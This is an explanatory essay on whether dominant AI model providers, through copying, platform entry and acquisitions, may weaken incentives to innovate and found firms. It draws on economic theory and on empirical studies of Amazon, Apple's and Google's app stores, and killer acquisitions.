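# Will dominant AI systems erode human incentives to innovate and found firms?

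## What makes inventing something or founding a firm worth the risk?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of other model providers train general AI models, which write, program and analyse on request, and sell access to them. Thousands of other firms buy that access and build products on it, such as software that drafts contracts for lawyers or answers a shop's customers. Others build on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can run without its maker's service. Both kinds are application firms. A model provider can copy an application firm's product, undercut its price or buy the firm, and the models increasingly invent things with little human help. Whether this will discourage people from inventing and founding firms depends on why they do either, which economists were debating long before AI.

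A platform is a product or marketplace on which other firms build or sell, such as Amazon's store or Android, Google's operating system for phones. A general AI model is also a platform when other firms build applications on it. An outside firm's contract-drafting software is a complement to the model because it makes the model more valuable to its users. If the model's provider adds contract drafting to its own chatbot, the same software becomes a substitute, a product that competes with the provider's. Economists call the provider's move platform entry.

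### The founder's decision

A would-be founder weighs the expected payoff of a venture against the cost of trying. The expected payoff is the chance of success, times the value of the firm if it succeeds, times the share of that value the founder keeps. The cost of trying is the money spent plus the income the founder could have earned in a job.

In a hypothetical example, a venture has a 5% chance of being worth $100m. The founder puts up the full $3m cost and forgoes $1m in salary. The expected payoff is $5m and the total cost is $4m, so the founder comes out $1m ahead on average. But a larger company may copy the product after it succeeds, leaving the founder only 20% of the value. If *q* is the chance of a copy, the expected payoff becomes $5m × (1 − 0.8*q*), or $5m − $4m × *q*. Once *q* passes 25%, this falls below $4m and the founder would do better on average to stay in a job, even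 though copying matters only in the 5% of cases where the venture succeeds.

AI can make the attempt cheaper. If it cuts the cost from $3m to $1m, the founder has to recover only $2m, and the venture stays worthwhile until *q* passes 75%.

| Chance of a copy after success | Average gain if the venture costs $3m | Average gain if AI cuts the cost to $1m |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1m | $3m |
| 25% | $0 | $2m |
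| 50% | −$1m | $1m |
| 75% | −$2m | $0 |
| 100% | −$3m | −$1m |

Many ventures will get little of that saving. A new drug still has to go through trials in patients, and a new battery still needs a factory. The middle column still applies to these ventures, so their limit stays at 25%. If the chance of a copy rises from 10% to 50% for every venture, the cheap software venture is still worth starting, but the battery venture no longer is.

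Even for software, the protection is less secure than it looks in the table, because every rival can make the same saving. If many new entrants halve the value of success to $50m, the expected payoff before any copying is $2.5m, and the limit falls from 75% back to 25%.

A very small share of founders take most of the money. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) covers 157,669 American startups backed by venture capital, and their 248,454 founders, from 1987 to 2025. About 88% of the founders received nothing, usually because the whole founding team got nothing when the firm failed or investors took all the proceeds of a poor sale. Even when a firm was sold or listed its shares successfully, a founder had a 39% chance of having left earlier without a payoff. The average payoff was still $5.6m because the top 1% of founders took 79% of all the value.

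Someone indifferent to risk would accept a pay cut of up to $350,095 a year for an average like that, but hardly anyone is indifferent to risk. Azevedo and colleagues put the largest acceptable pay cut at $28,197 for a moderately cautious person (roughly, someone who gets the same extra satisfaction from each doubling of spending). Using earlier data, Hall and Woodward (2010) similarly concluded in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* that a more cautious person with less than $0.7m in assets would do better in a salaried job. So the limits of 25% and 75% in the invented case are generous, since a cautious founder would give up sooner.

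Because of this skew, the effect of copying also depends heavily on which firms are copied. A large company has the most reason to imitate products that sell very well. If it copied only the firms of the best-paid 1% of founders and left those founders a fifth of their payoff, the average payoff across all founders would fall by about 63%, even though the other 99% would not be copied.

The income a founder gives up depends on how long their pay stays low as well as on the salary they left. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2020) argue that the expected wait for a first product is critical for people with high earnings, because the pay of founders who run their own firms rises substantially once a product exists. They find that technological shocks that changed this wait more in some industries than in others can explain changes in how many people founded firms and who they were. If AI shortens the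 wait, founders will give up less income.

### Who keeps the value

In economics, appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that its maker keeps. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the classic explanation of why it is usually low. An invention is essentially information, which is expensive to discover and cheap to pass on. Buyers cannot judge its worth until they see it, and once they have seen it, they have it for free. Using it in a product reveals at least part of it to everyone else, and employees who change jobs take it with them. Patents help, but Arrow doubted that any law could make something so intangible fully ownable. Because invention is also risky, and hard to insure without reducing the inventor's effort, he expected private firms to do too little of it.

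Arrow also saw that once an invention exists, society benefits most if everyone can use it for no more than the cost of passing it on. Copying therefore has some benefit, and any rule against it reduces that benefit.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming have kept about 2.2% of the total gain to society from their innovations since the Second World War, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his work. By his estimate, they captured about 7% in the first year, and these extra profits then shrank by 20% a year. The share varies widely by industry. Drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part of the gain, while almost all the gain from advances in weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public, goes to users.

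A great deal of invention happened even though innovators kept only that 2.2%, so it is too simple to say that copying kills invention. Founders need enough money to cover their costs, and a small share of an enormous gain can provide it. (The $100m in the hypothetical case is already such a share, because it is what the firm would be worth to its owner, which may be far less than what the product is worth to the public.) Founders have always kept only a small share of the gains, but the danger is that this share will fall further and no longer cover the cost of trying.

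When an inventor doesn't capture the value of an invention, a bigger firm with better means of selling often does. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece describes how the British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, brought it to the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Royal Crown, a small drinks company, was first with cola in a can and first with diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost at once and took away any real advantage. Teece argues that technology is usually easy to imitate, since rivals can "invent around" many patents at modest cost, and that a product also needs what he calls complementary assets, such as marketing, manufacturing and support after the sale. Where imitation is easy, the profit tends to go to whoever controls those assets. Winter (2006), in *The Logic of Appropriability*,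 credits Teece with filling a significant gap in earlier theory.

An application firm can be badly placed if its product is a small amount of software built on a rented model. Others can reproduce the product quickly, and the model provider may already have the customers, the brand and the model itself. A firm is in a better position if it holds records nobody else has or if hospital buyers have trusted it for years.

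### Schumpeter, Arrow and market power

Joseph Schumpeter disputed the view that large, powerful firms are bad for innovation. *Creative Destruction* (Schumpeter 1950), chapters from a book first published in 1942, describes capitalism as a process in which new products and methods keep destroying old ones. On this view, competition from new technology that threatens an established firm's existence matters much more than competition from a rival shop with slightly lower prices. But people will attempt new things only if they can hope for unusual profits, at least for a while. Schumpeter argued that nobody would open up a new field if anyone could enter it instantly, and that new products are "hardly conceivable" under perfectly prompt competition. Patents, secrecy and even some restrictive practices give the innovator time, and he compared them to brakes, which let a car go faster than it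 otherwise would.

Arrow asked the narrower question of who gains more from an invention, a monopolist already earning a profit or an inventor in a competitive industry. His answer was that the monopolist gains less, because part of the new profit merely replaces the old. In a made-up example, buyers take 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price, and each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist does best by charging $80, selling 20 units and earning $400. If an invention cuts the unit cost to $10, the monopolist's best price falls to $55 and its profit rises to $2,025, a gain of $1,625. In a competitive industry, the price before the invention is $60 and nobody earns a special profit. An inventor there can license the method to all producers for $45 a unit, which brings the price to $55, and gain the whole $2,025.

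The gap is proportionally wider for small improvements. If the invention only cuts the unit cost to $50, the monopolist gains $225, while the inventor in the competitive industry gains $400.

Arrow's comparison rests on the strong assumptions that the monopolist faces no threat from new competitors and that the inventor can easily collect royalties. He conceded that a monopolist might be better able to capture the returns from an invention, which was Schumpeter's concern, but insisted on weighing this against the weaker incentive to invent when a firm already earns monopoly profits.

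Shapiro (2012) argues in *Competition and Innovation* that Arrow's and Schumpeter's positions fit together. Firms innovate when a better product would win them profitable sales (contestability) and imitators cannot quickly take those sales away (appropriability). Arrow's secure monopolist has no sales to win because it keeps its customers anyway, while Schumpeter's innovator under instant competition loses its new sales to imitators. Shapiro adds that firms also need to combine complementary assets, which affects their ability to innovate more than their incentive and sometimes favours mergers.

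Philippe Aghion and colleagues reached a related compromise between the two views. Treibich's *Innovation, growth, and the missing pieces* explains that their work describes a nonlinear relationship, in which competitive pressure leads firms to innovate to escape their rivals, while other conditions weaken the motive. The best-known version is an inverted U, with innovation highest at a moderate level of competition. Noahpinion's *A Nobel for thinking about long-term growth* reports that some causal studies support the curve and others fail to find it. The same essay says it is easy to see the current AI race as an example of close rivals pushing one another to innovate.

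That may well be right about the model providers, but it leaves the question largely open for the firms that build on them. Schumpeter defends market power as a reward for the innovator. When a provider copies an application firm's product, that reward goes to the provider instead. Shapiro makes the general point that when one firm can capture more of the value of its innovations, others may capture less of theirs and so innovate less. Fierce competition among three or four providers could speed up model development and still leave outside founders with less to gain.

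### Two threats and three outcomes

Founders might fear an AI provider's market power. Such a provider controls an input that application firms need and may sell products that compete with theirs. It can reduce the share of value they keep, or raise their costs by charging more for access. Founders might also fear AI's ability to do what they and inventors do, which lowers the value of success before anyone takes a share. If customers can get working contract software from a model in an afternoon, few will pay a startup for the same thing, whether the model comes from a monopolist, one of twenty competing providers or a free download.

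More competition among AI providers would weaken the threat from market power but not the threat from capable AI, which it might well hasten by making good models cheaper. In practice the two threats often occur together, since a model that programs well also helps its provider copy others' work.

Schumpeter anticipated something like the threat from AI's abilities. In a later chapter of the same book, *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, he predicted that teams of trained specialists would make innovation routine and that entrepreneurs would lose their function, much as mechanised warfare had made the armoured knight unnecessary. This did not require monopoly, only that progress become automatic. Langlois (2002), in *Schumpeter and the Obsolescence of the Entrepreneur*, calls the thesis wrong and says that it confuses two quite different kinds of economic knowledge. The startups in Azevedo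 and colleagues' records, all founded decades after Schumpeter's prediction, suggest that Langlois has been right so far. Schumpeter himself held that the entrepreneur's job was to get things done against resistance, not to invent, so an AI that invents would not automatically replace the founder, though one that could also run the company might.

"Less entrepreneurship" can mean fewer firms, different firms or less ambitious ones. One can happen without the others, so a count of registrations can miss important changes. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, studied company registrations in China up to the end of 2024, treating the release of ChatGPT as a sudden fall in the cost of starting up. New firms surged in places with more AI skills, but the entire increase came from small firms, and fewer large firms were founded. The new firms also had less capital and smaller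 founding teams.

Ambition is harder to observe, since a firm's size and funding don't reliably show how large its idea is, but Arrow gives a reason to track it. The inventor of a modest improvement can in principle collect its whole benefit, while a radical invention lowers the price and so passes part of the gain to customers. The market is therefore already biased against major inventions, and copying could add to that bias. Founders may choose products too small to interest a model provider, or avoid the kill zone, the range of products near a dominant firm's business that investors will not fund. The number of new firms could then reach a record high even as fewer of them attempt anything a model provider would want to own.

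## Does outside innovation fall when a platform copies or enters its partners' markets?

Software developers worried about platforms copying their products long before AI. In the early 2000s, Karelia Software created Watson, a program that complemented Sherlock, the search tool on Apple's desktop computers. Apple then updated Sherlock to do much the same as Watson. Developers still call this kind of copying "sherlocking". Colangelo (2024), in *A Competition Law & Economics Analysis of Sherlocking*, argues that copies are likely to benefit consumers at first, through more choice and lower prices. On this view, only a long-term loss of innovation would justify antitrust action, and Colangelo considers that loss uncertain. Economic theory can show when to expect such a loss, and studies of Amazon, Android and Apple's App Store show how sellers and developers reacted when the platform's owner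 entered their market.

### How copying steers startups

Motta and Shelegia (2025), in *The "Kill Zone"*, consider a monopoly platform and a startup that sells a complement to it. The startup threatens the platform because it could use its success to build a competing one. An earlier version, *The "kill zone"* (Shelegia and Motta, 2021), gives the example of Netscape, whose browser ran on Windows and made Windows more useful. But Bill Gates wrote in 1996 that Netscape's strategy was to make Windows "all but irrelevant" by turning the browser into a full operating system. Microsoft invested heavily in its own browser, and Netscape soon had to give its browser away.

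In the model, the startup first chooses whether to work towards a competing platform or another product that does not compete. The platform's owner sees this choice and decides whether to pay to copy the startup's existing product. The startup then decides whether to pay to finish its new product.

The 2021 version assumes that the startup needs outside investors to build a competing platform, and that they will lend only part of the cost because they can't be sure the founders will work hard. Suppose the new platform costs $10m and investors will put up at most $7m. The startup has to cover the other $3m from the profits on its existing product, which are $4m. If the incumbent copies that product, those profits drop to $1m and the startup is $2m short. Even if the copy costs the incumbent $2m and brings in only $1m, it is worth making if it protects a monopoly worth $20m.

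The startup can anticipate this. If it tries to build a competing platform, it will end up with $1m and an unfinished project. If it plans a second complement, the platform has no reason to lose money on a copy, so the startup keeps its $4m plus whatever the new product earns. It therefore chooses the complement, even if customers would have gained much more from a second platform. An outside observer would see a healthy startup with a new product and no sign of copying.

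In the 2025 version, copying reduces the profits the startup could expect from its new platform, so the startup no longer wants to build it, even if it has the money. Shelegia and Motta also describe a simpler motive for copying, which is that cheaper complements let the platform charge more for its own product. Yet the platform may choose not to copy, even when copying would be profitable, if the startup is working on another complement that will make the platform more valuable.

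This theory concerns the direction of innovation more than its amount, since startups avoid the kill zone but continue to make things. In *The Kill Zone*, a summary for general readers, Motta and Shelegia add that society isn't always worse off when a new platform doesn't get built. If the platform would mainly have taken over existing profits without creating much new value, building it would have been a waste. They also expect systematic copying to be too costly for a platform to sustain in the long run, but this depends on copies staying expensive.

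### Copying with private sales data

The owner of a platform can often see how well other sellers' products are selling. Madsen and Vellodi (2025) show in *Insider Imitation* that if a regulator stops the owner from using this information, innovation can rise because founders feel safer, but it can also fall.

Madsen and Vellodi (2022), in an earlier draft of *Insider Imitation*, set out the model in full. The platform first commits to a policy on copying. An entrepreneur who knows this policy and the cost of developing a new product then decides whether to go ahead. Nobody knows how popular the product will be until it goes on sale. The platform then sees the sales figures and can copy the product at a fixed cost. It also earns something from the original product, for example through a commission, so it doesn't want to scare all the entrepreneurs away.

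Copying a product costs the platform the same however well the product sells, so bestsellers are the best targets. In the hypothetical example below, a copy costs $1m and the platform gains all the profit the original maker loses.

| Sales of the original product | Profit the maker loses | Platform's gain after paying for the copy | Platform's gain per dollar the maker loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 times the average | $1.2m | $0.2m | 17 cents |
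| Average | $2m | $1m | 50 cents |
| 10 times the average | $20m | $19m | 95 cents |

A platform with access to sales data will copy every product that sells above some threshold and leave the rest alone. This threshold depends on the right tail of demand, meaning the rare products that sell far more than average. When a category's tail is thick, a few hits account for much of the total demand. The platform can take as much profit as it wants from those hits alone, so it sets a high threshold.

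Suppose it is ten times the average. To attract more entrepreneurs, the platform has to stop copying some of the hits, and it gives up 95 cents for every dollar that it leaves with their makers. If the regulator bans the use of sales data, the platform has to copy without knowing which products are hits. Sparing a product at random then costs it only 50 cents for every dollar left with the makers, so the platform takes less and more people innovate.

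With a thin right tail, most demand is for products with middling sales, so the platform has to copy many of them to take the same total, and the level may fall to 0.6 times the average. At that level, restraint costs 17 cents per dollar without a ban and 50 cents with one, so under a ban the platform takes more and fewer people innovate.

In every category, a ban also gives the platform less reason to encourage new products, because it earns less from each one when it can't pick the best to copy. This adds to the harm in thin-tailed categories, which Madsen and Vellodi call "incremental", and works against the benefit in thick-tailed or "experimental" ones, where innovation is certain to rise only if the tail is thick enough. They also show that a long ban with an expiry date encourages more innovation than a permanent one.

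Startups seem to belong to the experimental kind, because a few founders earn most of the money, although a founder's payoff depends on more than demand for the product. If application firms are similar, a ban on using their data would probably encourage them to innovate. But this result holds only if copying costs money. If AI made copies free, the last column of the table would read 100 cents in every row. Sales data would no longer help a model provider choose what to copy, so in this model a ban would make no difference.

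### Amazon's sellers

Amazon sells goods itself and runs a marketplace for other sellers. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, sampled 163,853 products that only outside sellers were offering in June 2013. By April 2014, Amazon had started selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. It was more likely to start selling products with higher prices, stronger sales and better reviews. The odds of entry were 25% higher for a product with an average rating above four stars than for one with no rating.

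At a steady pace, 3% in ten months comes to about 10% in three years, well below the 25% at which the hypothetical $3m venture stopped being worthwhile. However, the 3% is an average over all products, and Amazon was more likely to enter the successful ones, so a founder whose product succeeds faces a higher risk.

To estimate the effects, Zhu and Liu matched each product that Amazon had entered with a similar one that it had not. Customers seem to have benefited from Amazon's entry. They saved an average of $1.84 in shipping, prices were about the same, and the products moved up the sales rankings. But the original sellers were six percentage points more likely to have stopped offering the product than sellers of the matched products, although more than 40% had stopped in both groups.

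Zhu and Liu then compared 954 sellers who had faced Amazon's entry with 1,527 who had not. The affected sellers cut the total number of products they offered on Amazon by 24.1% relative to the others. They also became slightly less likely to use Amazon's storage and delivery service, even though sellers who used it faced somewhat lower odds of entry. Amazon had entered an average of 1.59 of each affected seller's products in the sample. But the sample covered only one product in 200, so Amazon may have entered many more of their products, and sellers may not have been reacting to just one bad experience.

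Of the field studies, this one gives the clearest evidence of discouragement among sellers. Its evidence about invention is weaker, because a new listing on Amazon need not be a new product, and a seller who leaves Amazon can offer the same goods on eBay.

### App developers

A founder deciding whether to start a company has to react to the threat of entry before the platform has done anything. Wen and Zhu (2019) measured this reaction in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*. Apple and Google often follow each other into the same areas, so when Apple launches its own app in one, Android developers there have reason to think that Google will be next. Wen and Zhu identified 31 cases from 2007 to 2015 in which Apple had entered its developers' markets. Google entered the same area 84% of the time, and Apple was first in 80% of those cases.

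They studied flashlights, podcasts and Guided Access (a feature that locks a device to a single app) in detail. Compared with other developers' apps in the same category, innovation on the threatened apps fell by 5.1% and their prices rose by 1.8%. The developers seem to have taken what profit they could while they still could. They also shifted effort to other apps, releasing 4% more updates to their unthreatened apps and 3% to 10% more new apps.

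Developers of popular apps, by contrast, increased innovation by 7.8% on the threatened apps and by 15% on their others. Wen and Zhu had predicted this, reasoning that a developer with many users might be able to compete with Google or become an attractive acquisition. Many of the threatened apps, such as flashlight apps, had similar features, so less work on the less popular ones may have been no great loss. Wen and Zhu call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous, because the developers may also have moved into less lucrative areas.

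Google's launch of its Photos app in May 2015, by contrast, led developers of photography apps to release more major updates. In *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016) followed 1,266 photography apps on Android for three months before and after the launch, comparing them with 5,700 entertainment apps. They separated major updates from routine fixes by searching developers' update notes for words such as "new" and "feature". After Google's entry, a photography app's chance of getting a major update in a given month rose by 9.6 percentage points relative to the entertainment apps. That is a very large increase, as only 1.8% of all monthly observations included a major update.

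Foerderer and colleagues found more support for the explanation that Google had drawn attention to photography apps in general than for the explanation that developers were racing to keep up with Google. If developers had been racing, apps that lost favour with users should have innovated more, but ratings did not fall on average, and apps whose ratings did fall were no more likely to get a major update. Users did write more reviews of rival apps, which gave their developers more customers and more suggestions. When Foerderer and colleagues accounted for the extra reviews, their estimate of the effect after the launch fell from 7.1 to 4.5 percentage points, though this may partly be because major updates prompt people to write reviews. The published version of *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, which covers 6,620 apps, adds that the attention effect was strongest for larger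 and more diversified developers.

Google had given no notice of Photos and had largely stayed out of its developers' markets until then. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also means the comparison cannot show whether developers innovate less when they expect Google to compete with them. Three months is also too short to show whether they later became discouraged.

Leyden (2026), in *Sherlocking*, studied 23 occasions between 2016 and 2021 when Apple entered a market in its own App Store. He used similar Android apps as a comparison and examined nine months of data before and after each entry. Fourteen of the entries were separate apps, such as Translate, and nine were features of the iPhone's operating system, such as improvements to the camera. Across seven measures of pricing and quality, 68% of the estimates for individual markets showed no statistically significant change. The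 average frequency of updates barely changed. The number of new apps from other developers fell by an estimated 2.6%, which was also not statistically significant.

Leyden concludes that a general ban on platform entry would block many harmless cases. His results make it hard to argue that entry always causes serious harm, but they don't prove that it has no effect. Some of the markets were so small that the study could have detected only a huge change. The radio market, for example, had three apps in Apple's store and four in the comparison group. The margin of error for new apps runs from a fall of about a quarter, which would be serious for anyone worried about founders, to a rise of about a quarter.

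The effects also varied by app and by how Apple entered. Ratings fell sharply for the apps most similar to Apple's product but rose for less similar ones. Other developers' average prices rose by $1.17 after Apple built a feature into the operating system, compared with $0.15 after it launched a separate app. Most of the overall price increase came from free apps starting to charge. Leyden suggests that a built-in feature forces developers to change their business more drastically because every user already has it and cannot remove it.

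### Why the results differ

*Friends or foes?* (Zhu, 2019), a survey of earlier studies, concluded that platform owners enter their partners' markets for various reasons and that the effects depend on the setting. *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) found that Apple's own apps encouraged other developers to innovate, whereas Google's apps on Android had a negative effect. The Android finding is the opposite of what Google Photos alone would suggest.

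Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured.

| Setting | Products facing entry or its threat | The same firms' other products | New products from other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's marketplace | Sellers 6 points more likely to stop offering them | Total range, including entered products, down 24.1% | Not measured |
| Threat of entry by Google on Android | Innovation down 5.1% | Updates up 4%, new apps up 3% to 10% | Not reported |
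| Google Photos | Major updates up 9.6 points | Not measured | More new apps in the category |
| Apple's App Store | Little change in updates | Not measured | No clear change |

Wen and Zhu found that developers innovated less on the threatened apps and more on their other apps, a shift that looking at either group alone would have missed. These results fit Motta and Shelegia's prediction that developers will change direction, although flashlight apps were very unlikely to grow into a rival to Android.

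Attention can help a platform's partners only if customers have a reason to choose them. Someone who reads about Google Photos may try several photo apps because each does slightly different things. Amazon, by contrast, started selling the same products as its partners, often with free delivery. This increased demand for the products, but few of the new customers had a reason to buy from the original sellers. Leyden's results show both effects within the same markets, with losses for the closest substitutes and gains for less similar products.

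Platforms also differ in which products they target. Amazon went after successful ones. Halckenhaeusser and colleagues (2025), whose work Leyden summarises, found that Apple tended to enter categories with dissatisfied users, little innovation and a few dominant apps. A new competitor is more likely to help in a neglected category than in one where small firms are already doing well.

Firms that can leave a platform may respond differently to its entry than firms that can't. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite, 2024) studied Apple's launch of its Files app. Developers who also worked on another platform repositioned their products, while those who depended on Apple alone committed further to their existing products. Developers hardly reacted when Microsoft and SanDisk, also large firms, entered the same store. This suggests they feared Apple's control of the platform more than its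 size.

These studies all follow sellers and developers who had already started, and at most count the new products that appeared later. The data leave out anyone who considered making an app but took a job instead because they feared Apple would copy it. If such fear was already keeping many people out before a study began, the platform's entry into another market might change very little. The small effects in Leyden's data could mean either that copying hardly matters or that the people it would have discouraged had already given up.

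### Promising not to copy

Founders' products make a platform more valuable, so the platform wants founders to believe that it will not copy them. But once a product has succeeded, the platform can make more money by copying it. Founders know this, so a promise alone does little to reassure them.

Madsen and Vellodi assume in their model that the platform keeps its word, though they acknowledge that it would be tempted to break it. They propose that the platform publicly announce a budget for copying and remain free to choose its targets later. Founders then only need to trust the platform to stay within its budget, rather than trust it to follow a detailed list of forbidden products. Madsen and Vellodi think this commitment is realistic because large organisations already set budgets for their divisions.

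Intel tried to reassure the companies that built devices on top of its processors, according to Zhu and Liu's summary of Gawer and Henderson (2007). It competed with its partners only where their products contained new interfaces to its platform. Even then, it used its internal structures and processes to signal that it wanted its partners to make money. Earlier research by Gawer and Cusumano found that Intel sometimes entered a market because it was dissatisfied with its partners' products and wanted to stimulate innovation through competition.

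Zhu and Liu attribute Intel's restraint to its partners' investments, since making a device for Intel's processors often required a lot of spending that would be useless elsewhere. Without some assurance that Intel would hold back, partners would have spent less, and Intel would have had to develop the devices itself or sell fewer processors. A seller on Amazon usually risks much less, so Amazon has less need to offer reassurance. The pattern also appears within Amazon's marketplace, where Amazon was less likely to enter when sellers were answering many customer questions about a product, the sort of work Amazon would otherwise have had to do.

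Partners can also protect themselves. Huang and colleagues (2013), whose work Foerderer and colleagues discuss, found that software firms worried about a platform's intentions relied on patents, copyrights and their strength in sales and product support.

A model provider would find it harder than Intel to convince partners that it won't copy their products. A limited budget restrains copying only if copies cost a noticeable amount. If a few engineers with a strong model can reproduce an application in a week, the budget would have to be tiny to reassure founders, and outsiders could hardly check it because the same engineers and computers also do other work. Intel's other method may work better. A provider that depends on partners to bring its model into hospitals or factories has a reason to treat them well, and the partners can see that reason.

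### From app stores to AI models

When a model provider adds a function such as contract drafting to its chatbot, everyone who already uses the chatbot gets it. This is much closer to Apple building a feature into the iPhone than to Apple releasing a separate app, so the larger price effects Leyden found for built-in features are the relevant ones. Those effects may be a warning about how application firms will earn money, but they do not show that the firms will stop improving their products, because Leyden found no significant change in updates even after Apple had built the feature in.

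The attention effect could also carry over to AI. A lawyer who first tries contract drafting in a general chatbot may find it useful and then look for a better tool. This helps application firms as long as they can offer one. If each new model comes closer to matching their products, those products will become more like the Amazon goods that a customer could buy from either seller.

Application firms may find it easier than app developers to change platforms, since many can send their requests to another provider's model without rebuilding the whole product. Switching protects them if a provider raises its prices or restricts access, but that provider's own product will still compete for their customers after they leave. Having several providers also weakens the motive in Motta and Shelegia's theory, which assumes a monopoly, because a provider that already has strong rivals gains less by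 preventing another from emerging.

The greatest difference is how safely developers can move to other products. Wen and Zhu's developers had other products to move to because Google could not enter every market at once. Amazon entered only 3% of the products in ten months, and Leyden's 23 cases are spread over more than five years. A general model can improve at thousands of tasks in a single release, without its provider choosing to enter any of those markets. A founder who gives up contract drafting for tax advice may find that the next model does that well too. This threat comes from AI's abilities rather than from market power. The provider would not have copied anything, so even a perfectly credible promise not to copy would not remove the threat.

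## Do acquisitions by large technology companies deter new startups and their investors?

A large company that wants what a startup has made can buy the startup instead of copying its product. Founders often hope to be bought. *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions* (Jin, Leccese and Wagman, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which 58% of American entrepreneurs thought they would probably end up selling to an established company. The economist Eric Rasmusen argued in 1988 that the prospect of a sale can encourage people to start firms. A buyer has to pay founders at least what they could earn by staying independent, so some people will start a company mainly to sell it, which economists call entry for buyout.

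The rewards of selling to a tech giant can be very large. Among the acquisitions with known prices in *Tech Giants and New Entry Threats*, startups bought by the giants sold for an average of $1.75bn, compared with $198m for those bought by other information technology firms.

Yet some investors say they avoid startups whose products are close to the giants' own. Albert Wenger, a partner at the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures and an early investor in Twitter, called the kill zone "a real thing". In 2013 Snap, the maker of Snapchat, turned down an offer from Facebook, which then launched apps that resembled Snap's popular features. Some venture capitalists said they had stayed out of the giants' markets since then, although Snap survived and went public in 2017. ITIF's *Monopoly Myths* (2020), a sceptical essay from an American think tank, quotes a congressional report in which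 other investors described the same reluctance.

Fear of being copied could explain this reluctance. It is harder to see why acquisitions would discourage new founders, since being acquired rewards a founder for having started a company.

### Purchases that end a project

A company that already sells a drug may buy a rival project to shut it down, because a better drug would take some of its sales. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), followed more than 35,000 drug projects and found that acquired projects were less likely to continue if they overlapped with the buyer's own products. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) reports their estimate that such "killer acquisitions" made up 5.3% to 7.4% of all acquisitions in the pharmaceutical industry.

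The reasoning goes back to Arrow's point that a monopolist gains less from innovating because the new profit partly replaces the old. Teh and Wang, who wrote *Startup acquisitions and merger policy* as part of a research collaboration with Amazon, argue that this point applies less often than people claim. Arrow was considering cheaper ways to make the same product. A company that owns both an old product and a new one can set their prices together so that they take fewer sales from each other, and it may also be better than a startup at finishing the new product.

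Evidence of killer acquisitions in the technology industry is thin. Teh and Wang cite research by Gautier and Lamesch, who found that the leading technology companies discontinued a notable share of the startups they bought, but could not establish why. A company may have shut down a startup because it wanted only the staff. *Startup Acquisitions* argues that buying a startup for its staff can also do harm, even if the startup would never have become a competitor, because companies may hire people mainly to keep them from working elsewhere.

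Founders still get paid when a buyer shuts down their project. So killer acquisitions may harm patients and customers, but they don't explain why fewer people would want to found firms.

### Why early users might wait

*Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) describes how acquisitions could discourage founders even if the buyer keeps and improves everything it buys. In the paper's model, a startup with a better platform challenges a dominant one. Both platforms are free to users and earn money from advertisers. Users prefer a platform with many apps and many other users, which economists call a network effect. The app makers all start on the old platform and must pay to adapt their apps to the new one.

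Suppose that 100 app makers could adapt their apps to a startup's better platform, at costs spread evenly from zero to $100,000, and that the platform is worth $20,000 a year to each of them. If they expect the startup to stay independent for four years, adapting is worth $80,000, so about 80 of them will do it. If they expect the dominant company to buy the startup after a year, they can wait for the buyer to build the better technology into its own platform and make existing apps work with it. Adapting early then brings only one year's benefit, so only about 20 app makers will adapt.

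Ordinary users see few apps on the new platform, so fewer of them switch, and the startup has a smaller audience to offer advertisers. This lowers the startup's value as an independent company, which is all the founders would have if they refused an acquisition offer.

Suppose the startup would be worth $20m on its own with 20 apps, and $60m with 80. The dominant company would be worth $900m if the 20-app startup stayed separate, and $1bn if it bought the startup. If the dominant company can set the price, it pays $20m. If the founders can set it, they get $100m, the full value the purchase adds to the dominant company. If a ban on acquisitions convinced app makers that the startup would stay independent, it would attract 80 apps and be worth $60m. A founder who had to spend $50m on development would therefore go ahead under the ban, but not if the dominant company could buy the startup for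 $20m.

The result depends on bargaining power, which Kamepalli and colleagues define as the chance that one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In this example, founders are better off under a ban if the dominant company's chance is above 50%. Kamepalli and colleagues give several reasons to expect this chance to be high. Waiting does little harm to a large company, but a startup has to worry that the company will copy its product during the talks. Founders also have much of their wealth in one firm, which could end up worthless in a market where the winner takes nearly everything. Kamepalli and colleagues add in their slides that a single dominant platform has no rival bidder to push up the price.

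App makers have little reason to believe founders who promise never to sell, because once the new platform exists, a sale makes both the founders and the buyer richer. Kamepalli and colleagues suggest that this may be why some founders make a show of fierce independence or keep control through special voting shares.

Without network effects, the mechanism disappears because users choose whichever platform they think is better, regardless of how many app makers have adapted.

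### The startups that the buyer leaves alone

Teh, Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *Acquisition-Induced Kill Zones*, model how buying one startup affects another in the same field. Their model does not depend on early users. Suppose two startups are working on better search engines, and the dominant search company buys one of them along with its unfinished technology. The remaining startup had expected to compete with another small firm, but may now have to compete with the dominant company using the same new technology.

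The remaining startup can aim directly at the dominant company's product or choose a project that may turn out not to compete with it. Teh and colleagues show that its decision depends on how much it costs to finish a product:

- If the cost is low, the remaining startup always finishes its product, even though the dominant company will respond by finishing the technology it bought.
- At a middling cost, the dominant company will finish that technology only if the startup succeeds with a direct competitor. The startup foresees this response, chooses the project that may not compete, and drops it if it turns out to be too close to the dominant company's product. This is the kill zone. With nobody left to threaten it, the dominant company can leave the technology it bought on the shelf.
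- If the cost is high, the dominant company won't finish the technology even when it faces a successful competitor. The purchase has simply removed one of the startup's rivals, so the startup aims directly at the dominant company's product.

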